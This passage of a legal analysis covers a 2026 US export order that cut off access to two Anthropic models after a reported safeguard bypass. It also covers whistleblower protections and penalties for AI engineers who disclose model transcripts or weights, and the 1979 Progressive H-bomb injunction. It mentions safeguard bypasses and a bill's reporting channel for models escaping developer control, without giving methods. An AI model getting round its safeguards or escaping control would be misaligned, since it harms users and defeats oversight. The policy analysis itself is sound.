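Only one of these arguments reached a court. A customer raised it in the episode's best-documented case. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

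Legion asked the court to set the order aside and to issue a preliminary injunction blocking its enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes Legion's claims that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, allow. Anthropic was not a party. When asked about the case, it avoided criticizing the government and said it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership".

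Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court therefore did not rule on whether a model is technology or whether access is an export. A short-lived order is hard to test in court because the government can withdraw it before a judge decides.

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of advanced models. He pointed to the June 2 executive order, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. But he also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path. That threat puts pressure on developers to give access, even though the order makes it voluntary.

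Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer could see whether its model was covered. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips does not do this, and it does not settle whether a person who uses a model has received an export.

### Consequences for safety disclosures

Amazon's report shows that a warning about a model can lead the government to restrict that model. This may encourage a whistleblower who wants officials to act quickly, since the government responded within days and Anthropic fixed the reported bypass within weeks. But the government's response also cut off customers and researchers who had nothing to do with the flaw. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American model whenever a vulnerability surfaces,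 "regardless of who makes the claim". An employee who feared a shutdown might report a flaw only to the company, or not at all.

Reporting a bypass to the company may not keep it private either. Anthropic has promised to notify the government when it identifies significant bypasses, so an internal report could reach officials without its author's involvement. That promise is reasonable, since hiding a serious flaw would be worse, but it means an engineer's report may have legal effects well beyond a software fix.

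A shared scale for severity might reduce the risk of overreaction. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it would take an attacker to use, and how easily others could find it. An employee could report these scores without revealing the technique. Officials would probably want proof before acting, but the scores could help them decide how urgently to ask for it.

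The order also disrupted the work of people who find and fix such flaws. From June 12, Anthropic could not lawfully give its foreign safety researchers access to either model without a license. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was evaluating the models, lost access too. Rozenshtein observes that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to solve the problem that worried the government.

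For four days after the partial exemption of June 26, a foreign employee of Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the version with stronger safeguards. Investigating the reported bypass required Fable 5, so a foreign employee still needed a license to do that work.

Customers may respond to the risk of another order by limiting their foreign employees' access to AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to evaluate the nationality of AI users. If companies limit access this way, fewer people will be able to notice when a model behaves dangerously.

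Of the engineer's five documents, the order would have mattered most for Document D. Suppose the engineer worked on Fable 5 and planned to send the training recipe, architecture and some of the weights to a journalist in London. On the morning of June 12, the main legal obstacles would have been the engineer's contract and trade-secret law, since the government had disowned the control on weights. By that evening, sending the weights could have violated an order backed by criminal penalties. The engineer could argue that a fragment is not "the model", but relying on that argument would be reckless.

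The letter did not make the memo about a skipped test, the summary of scores or the saved transcripts controlled, because they are not copies of the model. The ordinary rules still applied to their contents. Under Commerce's theory, however, letting a British reporter type a question into Fable 5 was an export. Showing the same reporter an old transcript was an export only if the transcript contained controlled technology. A foreign manager could likewise read a transcript without controlled technology but could not rerun the prompt to check it.

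Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, so an employee acting alone might argue that the license requirement bound only the company. That argument would be risky for someone who knew about the letter and transferred the company's model anyway. An employee who didn't know about the letter would be much harder to convict of a willful violation, but still couldn't tell in advance whether a transfer was lawful.

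Anthropic announced the order, so its employees had notice of it. Another developer might not disclose such a letter, and the public control list would not show the new requirement. The four House members asked Commerce whether it had sent equivalent letters to other AI developers. An engineer at one of those companies would need to know before sending a model's weights abroad.

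## Penalties, and whether whistleblower laws excuse an unlawful disclosure

An engineer who sends model weights abroad without knowing about a secret license requirement will probably avoid prison but could owe a large civil fine. The two main US export statutes reserve criminal punishment for willful violations, but they let agencies fine people for honest mistakes. Neither statute has an exception for whistleblowers. The AI whistleblower bills in Congress would protect employees from retaliation by their employers but not from prosecution.

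### What a violation can cost

ECRA and the Arms Export Control Act have the same maximum criminal penalties but different civil ones. The civil figures below are from the January 2025 inflation adjustment.

| | ECRA (for the EAR) | Arms Export Control Act (for ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal maximum per violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
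| Mental state for a crime | Willfulness | Willfulness |
| Civil maximum per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Mental state for a civil fine | Usually none | Usually none |

The Atomic Energy Act has separate and heavier penalties for some disclosures of nuclear secrets.

As in Roth's case, a person generally acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which rule they are breaking. Wanting to protect the public doesn't change this, so an engineer who thinks "this is illegal, but people need to know" has the mental state that prosecutors must prove.

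A whistleblower statute could still help a defendant indirectly. If an engineer sincerely but wrongly believed that the statute authorized the disclosure, a jury could acquit because the engineer did not know the disclosure was unlawful.

Civil liability is close to strict. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties under an earlier export statute without proving that the exporter knew about the violation. Sending a controlled page abroad without a required license is an EAR offense that doesn't require knowledge, although some others do, such as storing a file while knowing that someone else will release it unlawfully.

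Each transfer can be a separate violation. Suppose the engineer emails one controlled page of Document C, the set of hazardous transcripts, to three foreign recipients, and each transfer needed a license under the EAR. The maximum combined civil fine is $1,123,422, even if the page has no market value. BIS can also issue an order barring the engineer from taking part in exports, which would make it hard to work for any international technology company.

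The likely penalty is much lower. BIS's guidelines tie the starting figure in ordinary cases to the value of the transaction, which may be almost nothing for a leaked page. The guidelines also count it as a mitigating factor if BIS would probably have granted a license, which could help an engineer who wrote to a regulator in an allied country. BIS can close a minor case with a warning letter, but it can seek a far larger penalty in cases it considers egregious, and deliberate violations are more likely to qualify.

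### The missing defense

The penalty provisions of ECRA and the Arms Export Control Act do not mention whistleblowers, the public interest or the danger that a disclosure reveals. A defendant can argue that the information was not controlled, that an exclusion or license exception applied, or that the violation was not willful, but cannot rely on either statute to argue that the warning was true and important.

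Congress wrote a whistleblower defense into trade-secret law, which gives immunity for confidential reports to officials. The export statutes have no equivalent, and given that contrast, it is hard to argue that Congress left one out by accident.

The remaining defense is necessity, a general defense for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court questioned whether federal courts may apply it when a statute does not provide for it. Even courts that allow the defense require an imminent harm and no reasonable legal alternative. An engineer will usually have an alternative, such as describing the danger without the controlled steps or giving the full transcript to a US official. The defense would be most plausible if an attack were hours away and only a foreign authority could stop it.

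After a conviction, a judge may still consider motive when choosing a sentence. This is limited comfort to someone deciding whether to speak, because they would already have faced arrest, a trial and legal bills.

### Self-disclosure and prosecutors' discretion

BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls both encourage people to report their own violations. In a voluntary self-disclosure, the person tells the agency what they sent, to whom, when and why, ideally before the government finds out from anyone else. Under BIS's guidelines, this halves the starting figure for the civil penalty. The agency may still refer the case for prosecution, and an engineer who knew the transfer was illegal would be admitting to a crime.

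A company can also have an incentive to report a whistleblower. It may be liable for what its employees export, so if it finds the engineer's email to a foreign regulator, it can reduce its own exposure by reporting the email to BIS. It also has reason to describe the engineer as a rogue employee. The engineer's report of the company's violations earns the company no credit, because under the EAR a firm's disclosure counts as voluntary only if it was made with the full knowledge and authorization of senior management.

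In practice, whistleblowers are protected by prosecutors' ability to decline a case. Prosecutors might decline because jurors may sympathize with a defendant who revealed a real danger, and because a trial could draw attention to what the government or the company ignored. Local federal prosecutors also need approval from the Justice Department's National Security Division before bringing export charges, which makes a hasty prosecution less likely.

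But no one has a right to prosecutors' leniency. In 2024 the National Security Division published a presumption against prosecuting companies that promptly report their own export crimes, cooperate and fix the problem. It wrote that policy for businesses, not individual employees. The government generally has five years to bring export charges, so an engineer whom one administration chooses not to prosecute could be charged under the next.

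### Protection from an employer

Anti-retaliation laws restrict what an employer may do to a worker who reports something, and they let the worker sue if the employer violates them. Immunity would restrict what the government may do to the worker. A worker can have either protection without the other. For example, a court might order a company to rehire an engineer whom prosecutors are charging with a crime.

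The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, deals only with retaliation. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish current and former employees and contractors for making certain reports. A worker would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to court if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

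The bill covers reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A company's own unlicensed export of an AI transcript would qualify as an AI violation, so the engineer could report it to BIS and be protected from retaliation by the employer.

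Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but criticize its wording about an appropriate response. Under that wording, a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defense. This could also increase the risk of an export violation, because a worker who has to prove more has a reason to hand over more technical evidence.

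Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill does not expressly protect a worker who refuses an unlawful order, which matters for export law. If the engineer were fired for refusing a manager's order to send controlled transcripts to a foreign contractor without a license, the bill might not help unless the engineer had also reported the order. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who refuses an order they reasonably believe would violate federal law.

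The bill does not limit prosecution. Its ban on waivers prevents a "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" from taking away a worker's rights, but a license requirement is none of these. A retaliation claim could make prosecution easier, because the engineer would have to describe what they disclosed and to whom, and the Labor Department would notify the employer of the complaint.

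### An unlicensed export and the word "lawful"

The bill protects a worker only for a "lawful act" of providing information, but it does not define "lawful". If the engineer shows a controlled page to a foreign manager without a required license, the company could argue that the report was unlawful and that the company was therefore free to fire the engineer.

The phrase comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies. Gitau and colleagues note that Grassley was one of the two senators who wrote that provision. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its report on the bill that the provision protected only lawful acts, so it would not cover illegal ones such as improperly making trade secrets public. This is strong evidence for a strict reading. Violating export law is at least as clearly illegal as the committee's example,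 and if "lawful" did not exclude crimes, it would be hard to see what the word excluded.

Courts have read similar language strictly. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not excuse a former employee who kept company documents in breach of his contract. In *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015), the Colorado Supreme Court considered a state law that protected workers from dismissal for "lawful" activities outside work. Coats had used medical marijuana, which Colorado allowed but federal law did not. The court held that an activity had to be legal under both state and federal law, so the company could fire him. The court was interpreting a different statute, but its reasoning applies well to an unlicensed export.

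There is a reasonable argument for reading "lawful" more generously. The word could refer to how a worker gets and delivers the information, which would exclude burglary or hacking, rather than to whether the information itself is restricted. The AI bill expressly covers dangers to national security, and the best evidence of such a danger will often be technical. Congress is therefore unlikely, the argument goes, to have meant to protect a worker's warning but remove that protection if the worker attached the evidence.

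The closest Sarbanes-Oxley decision, *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011), leaves some room for this view. Matthew Vannoy, an employee of the chemical company Celanese, reported the company to the Internal Revenue Service and broke company policy by sending confidential documents to his personal email account. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board still ordered a hearing on whether his conduct was lawful and protected. The decision may not help an engineer who exports without a license, because that breaks the government's rules rather than an employer's.

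The strict reading is therefore better supported, at least for a knowing violation, but it is harsh when the violation is innocent. Suppose the engineer shows a controlled page to a manager, reasonably believing that she has a green card, when she has only a work visa. The engineer may have committed a civil violation without being at fault. The bill protects a worker's reasonable belief that misconduct occurred and a reasonable belief that a colleague has authority to address it, but not a reasonable belief that the disclosure was lawful. Congress could add that protection in a sentence.

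The conflict will arise less often than the wording suggests, because a report to a US official in the United States is usually not an export. It is more likely to arise when the recipient is a foreign manager, a foreign national on an official's staff, or perhaps a foreign regulator. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, but the AI bill omits the word "Federal", so an engineer could argue that the EU AI Office is a "regulatory agency" under the bill. A court might well disagree, and Gitau and colleagues think the bill needs an amendment to cover even state regulators. The bill's list of protected recipients clearly does not include journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley, which has a similar list, did not protect two auditors who had spoken to a newspaper.

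An unlawful disclosure would not necessarily cancel protection for a lawful one. Suppose the engineer gives a senator a plain summary and also sends the underlying transcript to a reporter in London, and the company then fires the engineer. Under the bill, the engineer would have to show only that the report to the senator contributed to the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer for the export alone. Many companies could probably produce that evidence, which is a good reason to keep technical attachments out of a report.

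### *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*

The export rules are mostly regulations that agencies wrote under broad statutes. The Supreme Court has held that a regulation does not always count as "law" in a whistleblower statute. An engineer might hope to rely on that decision.

In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its air marshals, the armed officers who guard flights, about a possible hijacking plot. It then cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas to save on hotel costs. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without result, then told a reporter. The TSA restored the missions after members of Congress objected. When it later learned that MacLean was the source, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information, an unclassified category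 that its regulations protected.

The Whistleblower Protection Act shields federal employees who disclose certain dangers and abuses, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law" or an executive order requires secrecy. In January 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress had deliberately used "law" alone in the exception, because it had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute. The TSA's regulation therefore did not trigger the exception. The statute behind the regulation did not trigger it either, because it told the agency to make rules about disclosure but did not itself prohibit any disclosure. The dissenting justices thought the statute did prohibit MacLean's disclosure.

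The decision is less useful to an AI engineer than it may appear. It protected a federal employee's job but gave no one immunity from prosecution. It also interpreted the phrase "specifically prohibited by law", which sets a narrower limit on protected disclosures than the AI bill's "lawful". Someone who violates a valid regulation has not acted lawfully in any ordinary sense, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that properly issued regulations can have the force of law.

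The statutes also differ, because Congress told the TSA to write rules, whereas ECRA itself makes it unlawful to violate the export regulations. *MacLean* does not settle whether ECRA's provision counts as a specific prohibition by statute. The government would argue that it does. The engineer could answer that ECRA does not "specifically" prohibit disclosing a model's transcript, since only the regulations identify what needs a license.

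The distinction could matter under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It repeats the words "any lawful act", but it also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under the provision that MacLean used. A private engineer could argue that the draft adopts the Supreme Court's reading, which would protect a disclosure that only a regulation forbids. The employer would reply that the draft uses "lawful" twice and that borrowing a statute's categories does not remove that condition. Congress should write whichever result it wants into the bill.

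The borrowed provision also matters because the draft's definition of "AI violation" covers only violations of federal law, which is narrower than the definition in Grassley's bill. Protection for reports of a lawful but serious danger would depend on the draft's reference to the federal-employee statute, which protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That statute limits protection for disclosing information that an executive order keeps secret, with exceptions for some official channels.

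### Other whistleblower and AI safety laws

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The table compares them with two state laws and the EU's general whistleblower directive.

| Law or proposal | Status | Whistleblower protection | Secrecy or export clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) | Introduced in May 2025 | "Any lawful act" of informing officials, Congress or managers | None |
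| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2, 2026 | Similar, plus disclosures under the federal-employee statute | No export clause; the borrowed statute has secrecy limits |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on July 23, 2026 | None | Developers may redact reports for national security or to comply with the law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Developers may redact published documents on similar grounds |
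| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | None of its own; the state's general labor law applies | Developers may redact published documents |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force; applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026 | Protection from retaliation and from some legal liability | Does not affect laws protecting classified information |

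The protections in Grassley's bill could also become law through a different bill. Sayidali and colleagues report that he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical ones in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act but omits its whistleblower section. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the earlier draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models.

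The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report a "critical safety incident", such as stolen weights or a model that escapes its developer's control. It would not protect employees for using the channel. Officials would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. Only staff with a specific need to know could see the reports. Export rules would still apply if an engineer sent a controlled attachment and a foreign person on that staff opened it.

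The bill would also restrict the government's power to issue orders like the one against Anthropic. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bar the use of any other federal power for that purpose. Lutnick's order cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models, so the Commerce Department could argue that a similar letter had a different basis and was still allowed. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, which could last up to 45 days. An employee who did not know about a provisional order would have some protection, because the order would bind people outside the company and its affiliates only if they had actual notice of it and helped the developer do what it forbade. A willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

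California's SB 53 is narrower than Grassley's bill in some ways and broader in one. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The report must concern a violation of the act or a danger involving a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 is broader in that it does not use the phrase "lawful act", so a company that fired an employee over a technical export violation would need an argument that doesn't rely on that phrase.

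New York relies on its general labor law, which protects reports to supervisors and public bodies about legal violations or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The state's RAISE Act regulates what large AI developers must do and publish. Its redaction rules, like California's, cover how companies can keep sensitive details out of public documents, but not how an employee can report those details.

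Neither state could authorize an unlicensed export, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the US Constitution. For example, California allowed patients to grow marijuana for medical use, but the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress could still prohibit them from doing so. Similarly, California can forbid a company from firing an engineer for making a report, but it cannot prevent a federal prosecutor from charging the engineer for sending the same report abroad.

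Congress could also limit the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's clause on state law targets statutes such as SB 53 and RAISE. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A ban on retaliation probably falls outside the clause, because it does not require the developer to disclose anything. But a company sued for retaliation would have reason to argue otherwise, and the bill does not expressly preserve state whistleblower protections for AI workers.

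The EU directive comes closest to real immunity because it protects much more than a whistleblower's job. A person who reports a breach through the proper channels is not liable for breaking a restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal the breach. But the directive leaves laws on classified information untouched, and it does not excuse a person who committed a separate crime to get the information. The exception for classified information does not mention export controls, so an employee in Paris could argue that the immunity covers a breach of European export rules. The directive would not bind an American court trying an engineer who sent Document C from California.

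### Rewards for reporting export violations

S. 1473, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would amend ECRA to pay whistleblowers who report violations of the export rules, but its purpose is not to excuse unlawful disclosures. Senator John Barrasso proposed a full replacement text on the Senate floor on May 20, 2026, on behalf of Senator Mike Rounds. Its findings mention the diversion of advanced AI chips to US adversaries, but its rewards would apply to violations of any rule under ECRA.

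According to the Congressional Record (2026), a person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The Commerce Department would have to create a secure online portal, decide within 60 days whether a report was credible, and update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. Whistleblowers would not have to be US citizens, and they could report anonymously, although the department could require them to identify themselves before being paid.

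The bill would also forbid employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, but again only for a "lawful act" by the whistleblower. It would generally deny an award to someone who got the information by committing a crime, or through a job in compliance or internal audit. One exception is for people who gave the information to their supervisor or a senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier. Read literally, that exception applies even to information someone obtained through a crime. It would allow the department to pay the award but would not excuse the crime.

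Under S. 1473, an engineer who discovered that the company had let a foreign contractor read controlled transcripts without a license could report this to BIS and might receive an award. The bill would not help an engineer who sent the same transcripts to a foreign regulator to warn of what the model could do. That engineer would be the violator, and a colleague who reported the transfer could claim the award. For a single civil fine of $374,474, the award would be between $37,447 and $112,342.

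## Restricted Data and the 1979 Progressive case

Under the export rules, an engineer who gives a controlled document to an American official in the United States usually has not exported it, and publishing the document can take it outside the EAR. The Atomic Energy Act, however, can punish the disclosure of nuclear secrets to "any individual or person", including an American, and it has no exclusion for published information. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article, though it did not accuse the writer of seeing any classified documents.

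### The definition and its origin

The definition of Restricted Data in the 1954 Act covers "all data concerning" atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material and its use to produce energy. It does not mention who created the data, who owns it or how many people already know it.

Congress arrived at this wording after starting from nearly the opposite position, as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts. The "Dissemination of Information" section of Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have left basic science free and let a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, restrict only the related technical information. McMahon's committee found that line hard to draw, and early in 1946 it also learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. By April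 the committee had renamed the section "Control of Information" and replaced both kinds of information with a single category, which would stay secret until the commission decided that publication would do no harm.

The 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private industry but kept the Restricted Data category almost intact. It added the word "design" to the part of the definition on weapons. Quist explains that it also made declassification easier. The commission had been allowed to release data only if publication would not adversely affect the nation's defense, but the 1954 Act permitted release if there was no "undue risk". Officials could now accept a small risk in return for scientific or industrial progress, and they released a great deal of data over the following decades.

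### How information enters and leaves the category

Information enters the category automatically, but it leaves only when officials act. They can release it in three ways:

- The Energy Department, which inherited the commission's powers, can declassify it.
- The Energy and Defense Departments can together move data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name this is still secret, but soldiers can read it with an ordinary military clearance.
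- The Energy Department and the head of the CIA can move information about foreign nuclear programs into the ordinary classification system.

The list includes neither publication by a private person nor a clerical mistake. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, told the House committee in 1980 that he doubted the government could take back a proper declassification. But he thought the contents of a document that staff had marked unclassified by mistake would still be Restricted Data, even if a member of the public had been reading it for years.

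This makes the category hard for outsiders to apply. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress in 1957 that only the officials who declassified atomic information knew for certain what they had released. As a result, he said, scientists dared to publish only what they knew was out of date.

Energy Department witnesses told the committee that no statute forbids merely possessing Restricted Data, so private citizens whose own work falls into that category can probably keep it, though Quist doubts this. The witnesses also said that private researchers who have never had access to government data need not submit their work for review. However, anyone who invents something useful in producing special nuclear material or atomic energy must either apply for a patent, which the department can then see, or report the invention to the department directly.

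### Offenses and injunctions

The Act has three main disclosure offenses. The House Committee on Government Operations gives the maximum penalties as they stood in 1980.

| Who can commit it | Mental state | Maximum penalty in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation | Life in prison or a $20,000 fine, or both |
| Anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used in either of those ways | Ten years in prison or a $10,000 fine, or both |
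| People with authorized access, such as government scientists | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the information is Restricted Data and the recipient is not authorized to have it | A $2,500 fine |

The first two offenses would be hard to prove against an engineer who took a nuclear transcript to a US senator, because the engineer would have little reason to expect anyone to use it against the United States. The engineer would be less safe sending it to the EU AI Office. The statute also covers an advantage to "any foreign nation", including an ally, and a prosecutor could argue that European officials would learn something useful to their own countries. Engineers with authorized access have the least protection, because the third offense requires no expectation of harm.

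If the Energy Department judges that someone is about to violate the Act, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an injunction to prevent the disclosure. This is easier than a prosecution because a conviction requires twelve jurors to agree on guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while one judge can grant a preliminary injunction after finding that the government will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

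### The dispute over private ideas

Officials disagreed for more than twenty years about whether Congress had meant to cover ideas that private citizens developed on their own. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, used internal files to reconstruct the argument in a study that the House committee appended to its report.

Attorney General Tom Clark gave the first opinion in July 1947. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. But he admitted that the law was difficult to apply to private work, and he suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about the source of the information. The commission passed his letter to the congressional committee in charge, which did nothing.

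For the next decade the commission avoided the question by letting companies see its data only under contracts and permits that imposed its secrecy rules. That stopped working in 1960, when several companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and might not need the commission's data to do it. The commission's staff eventually drafted a regulation, Part 26, to control what they called private Restricted Data. In the July 1964 draft, they asserted the commission's authority over information generated by a person who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity".

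Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act controlled private ideas. He argued in 1965 that such control would have been a drastic step, and that Congress would have mentioned it in the part of the Act that explains the reasons for its other controls. He thought that the sections the commission relied on either stated a policy without granting a power or applied only to contractors and licensees. Franklin Parks, the commission's lawyer, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but answered that Barrett had ignored the mood of 1946, when Congress wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb.

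The Justice Department accepted the regulation after the commission removed the references to criminal penalties. The New York City Bar Association then called the definition of Restricted Data "fragile support" for such a limit on private people and argued that the regulation would violate the First and Fifth Amendments. The American Civil Liberties Union called the rule a prior restraint. Harold Green, a law professor who had once worked for the commission, conceded that the statute authorized the rule but doubted that the Constitution allowed it. The commission revised the draft several times, sent the legal questions out for further study in January 1969 and never issued the rule.

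The government has the better argument from the text, because "all data" is hard to read as "all government data". The 1946 hearings also offer some support for its position. Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned the senators that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information "discovered or developed by private persons", so they knew about the gap when they wrote a broader law. But his remark does not show that they decided to close it for people with no connection to the government. Congress probably never considered that question directly. The bar association pointed out that important private nuclear research began only after 1954.

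Meanwhile, the commission restricted publication and research by making requests. In March 1950 it asked for cuts to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. According to Quist, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research. They also complied, so no court had to decide whether they were obliged to.

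### Morland's article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons, wanted readers to picture the hydrogen bomb as a mechanical object instead of an idea. According to Kirkus Reviews (1981), he pieced together how it works from encyclopedia articles, college physics textbooks, technical papers, interviews with scientists and government-approved visits to weapons plants. Some Energy Department officials apparently suspected a leak, but the government did not argue that in court.

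On February 27, 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent Morland's article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department's reviewers concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. Its general counsel told the editors by phone on March 1 that publication would injure the United States and help other nations. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defense programs, offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine's lawyer replied on March 7 that it would publish the article unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the following day.

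The request for a fact-check gave the government time to sue before publication. It also helped the government's case. After senior officials telephoned to say that the article would injure the country, the editors could still disagree, but they could hardly deny having "reason to believe" it would. An engineer who asks the department whether a document is Restricted Data would run the same risk.

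The government made two arguments about secrecy in court. The narrower one was that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. The broader one was that public information can become secret when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that threatens immediate and irreparable harm. On that theory, an article could be Restricted Data even if every fact in it were available in a library. The government compared Morland to a researcher on the Martin Luther King assassination who had argued that the names deleted from official files were public because he could work them out. A court had rejected that argument in 1978.

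The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. It relied on *United States v. Heine* (1945), in which a federal appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany. Heine had used magazines, catalogues, letters to manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair, all lawfully available to anyone willing to look. The precedent favored Morland, who, unlike Heine, had no foreign client. But Heine was charged under the Espionage Act, which does not make information secret because of its subject.

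The court sealed many of the briefs and affidavits, and Morland later objected that this hid evidence from the defense. The objection is serious because the case was about whether information was public, and defendants who could not read a secret affidavit could not search a library for its contents.

### The injunction

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal court in Milwaukee granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 against publishing the technical portions of the article. He believed it was the first time an American court had restrained a publication in this way.

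Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the weapon that he could not find in public sources. He relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who swore that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren also accepted much of the argument about combining facts, reasoning that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed skill to recognize what was relevant and ask the right questions. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

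Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that would take a large industrial base and a group of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country that already had both to avoid some blind alleys and build a bomb faster. He inferred that the knowledge was not as easy to acquire as the magazine maintained, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the United States first exploded one.

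Two Supreme Court decisions made it harder for the government to get an injunction. In the first, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down an injunction against a newspaper but suggested that the government could stop the press from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Warren held that technical information about the hydrogen bomb was comparable, because a nuclear war could begin without warning. The comparison is strained, because the United States was not at war and the harm was much less definite. A sailing date lets an enemy sink a particular ship within days, whereas Morland's article might have sped up an unnamed country's weapons program by an unknown amount.

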